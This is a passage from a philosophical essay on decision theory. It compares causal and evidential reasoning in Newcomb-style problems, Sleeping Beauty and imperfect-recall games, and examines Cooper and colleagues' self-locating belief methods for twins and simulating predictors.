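With thirding, a causalist expects to gain about $167 by taking one box, which is $250 divided by the average number of choosers, 1.5. With halfing, she expects to lose $125 by taking one box, so she takes both and is $250 worse off on average. The halfer goes wrong because she splits the probability of tails between two choosers, even though each chooser's act has its full effect.

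### Ratifiable policies that are not the best

The theorem does not work in reverse. A ratifiable policy need only be one that no *small* change would improve, so a much better policy may exist elsewhere. This can happen between exact copies with original-directed preferences. As a made-up illustration, take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2.5 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If both copies cooperate with probability p, the original's expected payoff is:

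J(p) = 3p² + 4p(1 − p) + 2.5(1 − p)² = 1.5p² − p + 2.5

| Probability of cooperating | Original's expected payoff | Slope | Causal gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1/3 | 2.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All three policies are ratifiable, though the middle one is the worst the copies could follow. Mutual defection is ratifiable because an agent who expects the other copy to defect, and thinks she is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate, will defect too. If she is the original, cooperating lowers her payoff from 2.5 to 0. If she is the duplicate, it raises the original's payoff from 2.5 to 4, a gain smaller than that loss.

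In general, mutual defection is ratifiable for such copies if twice the payoff for mutual defection is at least the sum of the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs. This condition holds here, since 5 is more than 4, but it fails in the donation game, since $2,000 is far less than $1,001,000.

In the illustration, what a causalist does depends on what she initially expects the other copy to do. If she thinks it will cooperate with a probability above one third, cooperating has the higher expected value, and noticing her own inclination to cooperate makes her more confident that the other copy will too. If she starts below one third, the same process leads her to defect. She could add a rule that agents should follow the best of the ratifiable policies, but CDT doesn't contain that rule. The rule would tell her to cooperate because all copies will follow it, but a causalist who currently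 expects defection doesn't think her own act can cause the other copies to follow it. Spohn's dependency equilibria similarly don't settle whether to cooperate, since they permit both mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains the difficulty by treating the causal calculation as a first-order approximation to the ex ante payoff. This approximation can be badly wrong for policies far from the current one. In the illustration, extending the slope at p = 0 to certain cooperation would predict a payoff of 1.5, but the true payoff is 3. The paper also proves that at least one ratifiable policy always exists, even with several players, as Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) had found for related equilibria in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*. The causalist's usual problem is therefore having too many ratifiable policies.

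That guarantee depends on randomization. In Conitzer's Three Awakenings game, Beauty wakes on three days and presses Left or Right each time, without remembering the other days. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it every time. Suppose she is sure that she presses the same button on both of the other days. Pressing Right today then earns her $100 more than pressing Left, because it raises her total either from $200 to $300 or from nothing to $100. A causalist therefore always presses Right and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have earned her $200.

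Everyone agrees that the three days are equally likely, so her credences can't be the problem. If she can randomize, her best policy is to press Right about 15% of the time, which is worth about $221 and is ratifiable. But a deterministic program can't randomize. Its best policy is to press Left every time, which isn't ratifiable, and CDT leads it to do worse. Cooper and colleagues restrict their results to agents who can randomize for this kind of reason. Deterministic copies in the donation game don't have this problem, because cooperating with certainty is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one.

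Ratifiability alone isn't enough to find the best policy, so computer scientists also search for good policies directly. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares algorithms on 61 problems with forgetful agents, including some about testing AI systems in simulation.

### Evidentialists need different beliefs

An evidentialist can also reach the ex ante optimal policy, but she has to be a halfer. She takes her act as evidence of what every copy in her situation does, so each copy counts the effects of all the copies' acts. If a world contains two copies, a halfer splits that world's probability equally between them, which cancels the double counting. A thirder gives each copy the world's full weight, so an evidentialist who is a thirder counts the world twice.

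The predictor that tosses a coin shows all four combinations. With $1,000 in the transparent box, they require the following prizes before an agent takes only the opaque box:

| Basis for the choice | Takes one box if the prize is above |
|---|---|
| Ex ante payoff | $2,000 |
| CDT with thirding | $2,000 |
| CDT with halfing | $3,000 |
| EDT with halfing | $2,000 |
| EDT with thirding | $1,500 |

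If the prize is $1,800, for example, an evidential thirder takes one box although taking both would be worth $100 more in advance.

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, argues for the same pairings with *Dutch books*, sets of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. One of them, from Christopher Hitchcock, works against a causal halfer in the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday a bookie offers her a bet that loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails. At each awakening he offers another that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. She considers both bets fair, so she will accept them if he adds a few cents. After heads she loses $15 and wins $10, while after tails she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she loses about $5 either way.

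Briggs constructs a similar trap for evidential thirders. The Sunday bet now wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and the bet at each awakening loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. An evidential thirder expects that if she accepts the awakening bet now, she accepts it at every awakening, so she values it at 1/3 × −$20 + 2/3 × $10, which is zero. She takes it if a few cents are added, and again loses about $5 whichever way the coin lands. Causal thirders and evidential halfers avoid all such traps, given some assumptions, including that an agent bets the same way at awakenings she can't tell apart.

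*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies the two successful pairings as alternatives to ex ante optimality. The pairings coincide when nobody can face the same decision twice in one run of events, because each world then has at most one copy at each kind of decision, and nothing needs to be divided or double counted.

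The evidentialist's version of the result is more fragile, because her act may also be evidence about copies in slightly different situations. In Conitzer's example, a three-sided coin lands heads, tails or on its edge with equal probability. After heads Beauty wakes once in one room, and after tails she wakes once in a similar but distinguishable room. If the coin lands on its edge, she wakes once in each. Pressing Left pays 3 after heads or tails, and pressing Right pays 2 at each awakening after an edge. Always pressing Left is the best policy, with an expected payoff of 2 compared with 4/3 for always pressing Right.

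When she wakes in the first room, Beauty gives heads and edge equal credence. A causalist values Left at 1.5 and Right at 1, so she presses Left. An evidentialist assumes that she would press the same button in the other room, so she values Right at 1/2 × 4 = 2 and presses it, which is the worse choice. Thirding would not help her, because it gives the same credences as halfing here. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2017) uses this idea to construct bets that guarantee a loss for evidentialists, whether they are halfers or thirders.

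### Whether thirding has support of its own

A causalist who adopted thirding only because it leads to profitable policies would be repairing her theory to get the verdict she wanted. It would also be odd for beliefs about a coin to depend on a theory of choice. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* makes this complaint about evidentialists who give up thirding to avoid losing bets. Someone unsure whether CDT or EDT is right would have to adjust her confidence in heads to match her confidence in each theory, which seems a bizarre way to learn about the world.

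Good payoffs are also unreliable evidence that a credence is correct. Conitzer adds a biased coin to Three Awakenings, so that Beauty has a 99% chance of playing the original game and a 1% chance of instead getting $100 each time she presses Left. A causalist with accurate credences still presses Right. If she swapped the two probabilities, she would press Left and earn more on average, even though her credences would be wrong. Conitzer gives more weight to the result for additive games, where the awakenings don't have to coordinate. He admits that even there, a halfer may reply that once she is awake she no longer cares what would have been best in advance.

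Some arguments for thirding don't depend on payoffs. If experimenters ran the Sleeping Beauty experiment many times, only a third of the awakenings would follow heads. Elga originally argued that if Beauty learns that it is Monday, she should consider heads and tails equally likely, because the experimenters could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. If she learns that the coin landed tails, she should consider Monday and Tuesday equally likely. Both conditions hold only if she gives each of the three possible awakenings a credence of one third.

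Briggs adds that a halfer's credences can change for irrelevant reasons. In a variant by Michael Titelbaum, a friend rolls a die and leaves Beauty a sheet of paper each day. If the roll is odd, the paper is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, and if it is even, the order is reversed. The color tells her nothing about the coin or the day. But after tails she is certain to see red at some point, whereas after heads she sees it only if the roll is odd. A halfer who wakes to red paper must therefore lower her credence in heads from one half to one third, and blue paper has the same effect. A thirder's credence is one third with or without the paper. The same instability would affect copies of a program that each read a different string of random digits before choosing. Briggs counts this as a reason, though perhaps a weak one, to prefer CDT to EDT, since evidentialists need to be halfers.

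Lewis gave a serious argument for the halfer view too. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so waking seems to give her no new information about the coin. Generalized thirding also has consequences that are hard to believe. If two cosmological theories are equally well supported, but one implies that a trillion times as many people have exactly your evidence, a thirder should be almost certain of that theory without any further observations. Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem depends on the frequency rule, but they had no firm view about whether the rule was correct. They also doubted that an agent should always treat her choices on other occasions as fixed while she reconsiders the present one.

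A causalist in the donation game doesn't need to settle most of this dispute, because she will cooperate if her credence that she is the duplicate is above 1 in 1,001. Elga's indifference principle would set that credence at one half, because it assigns equal credence to positions in the same world that the agent can't tell apart. Briggs notes that this principle is controversial, partly because someone who is lost may have no basis for any precise credence. Briggs also describes a weaker version that applies only to positions with a precise credence above zero. The weaker version would allow an agent to be certain that she is the original, and she would then defect. But she would have no evidence for that certainty, and her duplicate would be just as certain of being the original and would be mistaken.

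## Extending the simulation argument to twins and predictors that run no simulation

A causalist facing an exact copy can reach the ex ante optimal policy if she is unsure which copy she is. But a human twin isn't an exact copy, and a predictor may predict accurately without simulating anyone. Cooper and colleagues try to extend the argument to both cases. They look for self-locating beliefs under which CDT would permit the best policy whenever someone else's behavior correlates with the agent's, whatever the reason for the correlation.

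### Dependence functions

A *dependence function* F takes the agent's policy and returns the policy of another party. When there are only two acts, a policy is a probability p of cooperating, and F(p) is the probability that the other party cooperates given the agent's policy. An exact copy has F(p) = p. A copy whose faulty hardware does the opposite of what it chose one time in ten has F(p) = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), and a stranger whose choice is unrelated to the agent's has a constant F.

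The function records what the agent expects of the other party, whether the connection between them comes from a simulation, a shared upbringing or a gene. Cooper and colleagues also calculate the ex ante payoff by conditioning on the policy, as an evidentialist would. A causalist who plans ahead may get a different answer, because her commitments cannot influence a prediction based on the genes she was born with. The "best policy" in their results is therefore the one an evidentialist would pick in advance, and a causalist may not accept that she should aim for it.

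### Dorothea and Theodora

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, whom the police have caught robbing a bank. Each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. The police give Theodora a drug that stops her forming memories, and wake her twice to make her choice. Unless she stays silent both times, they treat her as a defector. Dorothea's payoffs, which are higher when her sentence is shorter, are:

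| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| **Dorothea cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Dorothea defects** | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea gets 2 more by defecting, whatever Theodora does. But she expects Theodora to reason much as she does, only less decisively. If Dorothea is certain to cooperate, Theodora still has a one in six chance of defecting each time she wakes, and if Dorothea is certain to defect, Theodora has a one in six chance of cooperating. In general, Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability:

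F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Although Theodora doesn't simulate her sister Dorothea, she behaves exactly as if she ran three simulations of her on each awakening, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and went against it with probability 1/6. If Dorothea models her this way, the model contains seven choosers: three simulations on each of two awakenings, plus Dorothea herself. Generalized thirding then gives Dorothea a credence of only 1/7 that she is the real Dorothea rather than a simulation.

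She can now work out what cooperating would cause:

1. If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2.
2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations on that awakening disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then raises Theodora's probability of cooperating from 1/6 to 5/6.
3. That helps the real Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates on her other awakening, which has probability F(p). The real Dorothea then gains 3.

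Causal gain from cooperating = 6/7 × 3 × 2p(1 − p) × 2/3 × F(p) − 1/7 × 2

The ex ante payoff is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², since both awakenings must go well. Four policies show how the two calculations compare:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Theodora's, on each awakening | Ex ante payoff | Causal gain from cooperating | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 2.08 | −0.29 | Yes |
| About 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.68 | 0 | Yes |
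| About 0.88 | 0.81 | 2.19 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.08 | −0.29 | No |

Cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best policy, and it is ratifiable. At that policy, cooperating gains a simulated Dorothea one third of a point on average, so the gains across the six simulated positions exactly balance the 2 points she would lose by cooperating if she is real. But cooperating with probability 0.36 is also ratifiable, and no policy is worse. Defecting with certainty is ratifiable too because, as with Neal's three simulations, one vote can't change a unanimous majority. Dorothea's unusual beliefs therefore let her choose the best policy but give her no reason to prefer it to the other ratifiable ones.

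Cooper and colleagues contrast this argument with theories on which the agent chooses the output of a shared procedure, so that one choice settles what both twins do. Here Dorothea affects either her own act or one of Theodora's simulations, never both, and holds the other six positions fixed. This makes the reasoning more recognizably causal, but also means she can get stuck at a bad policy. As in Newcomb's problem, the argument fails if the simulated Dorothea doesn't care what happens to the real one.

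### Which kinds of dependence simulations can reproduce

An exact simulation model exists only if F is a polynomial that we can write without negative coefficients, using both p and 1 − p. The formula for Theodora has a negative term, but we can rearrange it:

F(p) = 5/6 × p³ + 5/2 × p²(1 − p) + 1/2 × p(1 − p)² + 1/6 × (1 − p)³

Each term corresponds to a possible count of the three votes, from unanimous cooperation to unanimous defection. A negative coefficient would mean that Theodora responded to some count with a negative probability, which is impossible.

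Some simple functions fail this requirement. One is F(p) = 4p(1 − p), which describes someone who never cooperates with an agent who is certain of her act but always cooperates with one who tosses a fair coin. However many simulations of the coin-tosser this person ran, they might all defect. This person would then have to defect, as against an agent certain to defect, and so couldn't be sure to cooperate with the coin-tosser.

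Cooper and colleagues prove that when an exact model exists, the condition for ratifiability among exact copies also applies, so every best policy is ratifiable. The result doesn't depend on which simulation model the agent adopts, but it assumes that the parties randomize independently each time they act.

A modified story handles more complicated connections. Dorothea now takes a drug that has a 20% chance of confusing her, in which case she chooses at random. If she intends to cooperate with probability p, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora has the same probability of cooperating on *both* awakenings, so she cooperates on each one with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). The ex ante payoff is 2 + (0.8p + 0.1), so Dorothea's best policy is p = 1, which yields 2.9. But the square root isn't a polynomial in p, so no exact simulation model exists.

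An approximate model is still possible. Suppose Theodora runs N simulations on each awakening, finds what proportion cooperate, and applies the square-root formula to that proportion. As N grows, her behavior in the model approaches her real behavior. Cooper and colleagues show that this approximation works for any *continuous* dependence function (one without sudden jumps). The best policies in the approximate models approach the best policies in the real problem. Each is ratifiable in its own model, so there is always a sequence of ratifiable policies that approaches the best ones.

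That guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Cooper and colleagues give an example where adding tiny wiggles to the approximations makes *any* policy the limit of ratifiable ones. They reply that the best policy is a limit under every sequence of approximations, whereas a poor policy may need a very odd sequence. In Dorothea's case the natural approximation works well, and once N is large enough, intending to cooperate for certain is the only ratifiable policy. Her credence that she is really Dorothea is then 1/(2N + 1), which shrinks toward zero as the model improves. With a thousand simulations on each awakening, she would be 99.95% confident that she was not Dorothea.

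A *local* simulation model avoids this. Whether a policy is ratifiable depends only on what small departures from it would do, so the model needs to match Theodora's behavior only near the policy Dorothea expects to follow. If that policy is to cooperate with certainty, one simulation per awakening is enough. Dorothea then has credence 1/3 that she is herself, and cooperating is still better. Cooper and colleagues prove that local models exist exactly where the dependence function is *differentiable*, that is, has a definite slope. The ratifiable policies again include all the best ones. But Dorothea must now think that the simulations she might be in would have been different if she had followed a different policy, although her policy doesn't cause the difference.

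### Generalized generalized thirding

Cooper and colleagues finally drop the simulations. Their rule, *generalized generalized thirding*, weights each party by how strongly its policy responds to the agent's. Suppose the agent's policy moves a small fraction e of the way toward always doing act a. The other party's weight ρ and its response τ(a), which is itself a policy, must satisfy:

New F ≈ old F + e × ρ × (τ(a) − old F)

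In words, the other party's policy moves toward τ(a) at ρ times the rate at which the agent's moves toward a. The agent then assigns credence to being at a decision point s:

P(s) = ρ × expected number of visits to s ÷ the same product added up over all decision points

Here ρ is the weight of whichever party acts at s. If the agent is at one of that party's decision points, she expects her choice of a to make the party follow τ(a). A party that doesn't respond to her at all can have a weight of zero, and she then gives no credence to being that party. When every party is an exact copy and every weight is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary generalized thirding.

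In the story with the confusing drug, one permissible set of weights is 0.8 for Dorothea and 2 for Theodora. Theodora acts twice, so Dorothea's credence in being herself is 0.8/4.8, or 1/6. The methods give her very different beliefs at the policy of certain cooperation, yet they agree about the act:

| Method | Credence in being herself | Gain from cooperating if she is herself | Gain if she acts through Theodora | Expected gain |
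|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulations per awakening | 1/2,001 | −1.6 | +0.0012 | +0.0004 |
| One local simulation per awakening | 1/3 | −1.6 | +1.2 | +0.27 |
| Weights of 0.8 and 2 | 1/6 | −2 | +0.6 | +0.17 |

They agree because the expected gain is always the slope of the ex ante payoff, here 0.8, divided by the total weight. The weights affect the size of the gain but not its sign. So for any differentiable dependence function, the rule makes a policy ratifiable if and only if no slight shift would improve it. Every best policy is therefore ratifiable.

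Every simulation model is a special case, with weights equal to the number of simulations each party runs. But Cooper and colleagues construct a dependence function for which a weight of 2 is enough at a certain policy, even though no model that runs two or fewer simulations on average reproduces the function. So we can't always read a weight as the number of copies the agent might be.

### Poisoned wine

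Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of self-locating belief can cover every kind of dependence while meeting two modest requirements: it must be *faithful* and must not be *fanciful*. A theory is faithful if, whenever an exact copy of the agent has some chance of existing, it gives her some credence in being that copy and treats her doing an act as making the copy more likely to do it. A theory is fanciful if it ever gives her credence in being in a situation that has no chance of arising under her policy. Generalized generalized thirding meets both requirements.

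The proof uses a bottle of wine that a predictor poisoned yesterday if the agent's policy gives her any chance of drinking it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, leaving the bottle alone 0, and drinking poisoned wine −100. Her best policy is never to drink, because even a one-in-a-million chance of drinking would have led the predictor to poison the wine. The predictor's dependence function jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as p, her probability of drinking, rises above 0.

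Suppose she expects never to drink. If her theory isn't fanciful, she can't think that the wine in front of her might be poisoned, since under her policy it never is. She may give some credence to being the predictor, but if she is the predictor, her choice makes no difference, because nobody will drink the wine. If the theory is faithful, she must also give some credence to being herself with a bottle of good wine, in which case she would gain by drinking. So she has a reason to drink, and the best policy isn't ratifiable.

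Giving up the ban on fanciful beliefs doesn't help much. Cooper and colleagues show that any theory that always permitted the best policy would, in some problems, also permit every policy that involves randomizing, even though some of these do better than others. To do so, it would have to imply that the agent's act made no difference.

The extensions also need the assumption of independent randomization. In one example, a predictor simulates an agent and puts $3 in whichever of two boxes the simulation left, or in a random box if it took neither. The agent may then pay $1 to take one box. If she can randomize independently of her simulation, she should pick a box at random, which gains her 50 cents on average. If the two must always choose alike, any box she takes will be empty, so she should take neither. But if she expects to take neither, each box has an even chance of holding the $3,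 and paying $1 for one looks worthwhile.

This restriction matters for copies of computer programs. A program usually randomizes with a generator whose state is part of the program's state, so an exact copy with the same inputs will draw the same numbers. The restriction doesn't affect the donation game, because the best policy there involves no randomizing.

### Whether the beliefs are reverse-engineered

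A skeptic will suspect that Dorothea believes she is probably a simulation only because this belief leads her to cooperate. Cooper and colleagues say openly that they want to find "beliefs that *justify* good policies", and this aim also influences which models they accept. A predictor who can read a program's code might calculate its probabilities directly instead of sampling its acts, so the program could suppose that its whole policy passes through the dependence function at once. They reject this approach because it doesn't permit the best policy in one example, though they add that its recommendations are also unintuitive.

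The choice of weights gives the skeptic better evidence. An agent can always add a simulation whose vote the other party ignores, which changes her credences without changing what anyone does. The freedom extends even to exact copies. In the donation game with original-directed preferences, the definition allows a weight of 1 for the original and 9 for the duplicate. The agent would then be 90% confident that she was the duplicate, but would think that her act had only a ninth of its full influence there:

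0.9 × 1/9 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $1,000 = $99,900

With equal weights the gain is $499,500, so she cooperates either way. One could defend this by likening it to a choice of units, since a higher credence always comes with a proportionally smaller effect. But then the numbers aren't degrees of belief. An agent who is 90% confident that she is the duplicate should accept bets that she would refuse at 50%, and nothing about her situation determines which figure is right.

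Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that this is true of self-locating belief in general. If a man who thinks he is Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him with the same experiences, no physical process determines which of the two "he" is, so there is nothing for his credence to track. Adlam says that when people bet, such credences encode their goals. Someone who wants as many copies as possible to win their bets will act on different credences from someone with another aim. Adlam concludes that rationality requires nothing of these credences except, perhaps, that they obey the laws of probability.

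If Adlam is right, an exact copy in the donation game is free to adopt credences that favor cooperating, but she is just as free to be certain that she is the original and defect. Causalists could then cooperate but would not be required to. Adlam also thinks the view supports halfing in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which case causalists would lose the rule that makes the best policy ratifiable when the number of copies is uncertain.

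The same freedom doesn't obviously extend to Dorothea. Adlam's argument covers only observers who have identical experiences. Dorothea knows her own name and can presumably remember that nobody has drugged her to sleep, so she can tell that she isn't Theodora. Cooper and colleagues deliberately leave such evidence out. They want their method to work for twins who can tell themselves apart, and an agent who gave credence only to positions that matched her observations could not always reach the best policy. Although this is a good reason to omit the evidence from a method for finding policies, it doesn't justify Dorothea in ignoring it when she forms beliefs.

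It is also unclear what the agent could be other than herself. Neal's reasoning about simulations without experiences implies that an agent who knows she has experiences can rule out being a mindless model, let alone an entry in a table of statistics. If she also knows that Theodora runs no simulations, then she would be assigning a credence of 6/7 to something she knows is false.

Cooper and colleagues tentatively reply that whether an agent should identify with something may depend only on how it behaves or functions. On this view, an agent who believes that a prediction will match her act exactly should treat the prediction as an exact copy of herself, whatever goes on inside the predictor. This functional principle doesn't mention payoffs, so someone could hold it without having heard of Newcomb's problem. It also explains why an agent shouldn't change her choice on learning that the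 predictor has replaced its simulation with a formula that always gives the same answer.

But the principle is stronger than the usual functionalism about the mind. Functionalists generally identify a mind with how a system's internal processes are organized, and two systems can give the same answer to one question while working quite differently. The rationale also fits exact matches best. Theodora defects a sixth of the time even when Dorothea is certain to cooperate, so Dorothea would have to identify with someone who only roughly resembles her, and to a degree that depends on the slope of a curve. A causalist can add that replacing a simulation with a formula does change what her act might cause, which is all that matters under CDT.

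One could also decide without self-locating probabilities, as in Armstrong's anthropic decision theory. To choose her weights, Dorothea already has to know how Theodora's policy depends on hers, and with that knowledge she could calculate the ex ante payoff and pick the best policy directly. She would also avoid the policies at 0 and 0.36. The self-locating beliefs let her describe her choice so that each act is optimal by its effects, but this matters only to someone who already wants to remain a causalist.

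The generality of the method creates a further difficulty with the smoking lesion. Because a dependence function can represent any correlation, nothing in its definition prevents us from treating the disease as another party. Suppose an agent who refrains from smoking with probability p escapes cancer with probability 0.01 + 0.98p, the pleasure of smoking is worth $1,000, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. With weights of 1, she gives a credence of one half to being whatever determines whether she gets cancer:

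0.5 × 0.98 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $489,500

She would refrain from smoking, although smoking is harmless. The simulation argument avoids this mistake because no simulation of the smoker's choice gives her the lesion. To avoid it here, Cooper and colleagues would have to restrict what an agent may identify with. The natural restriction is to things that reason as she does, but that raises MacAskill's question again of where to draw the line between a predictor and a mere physical process.
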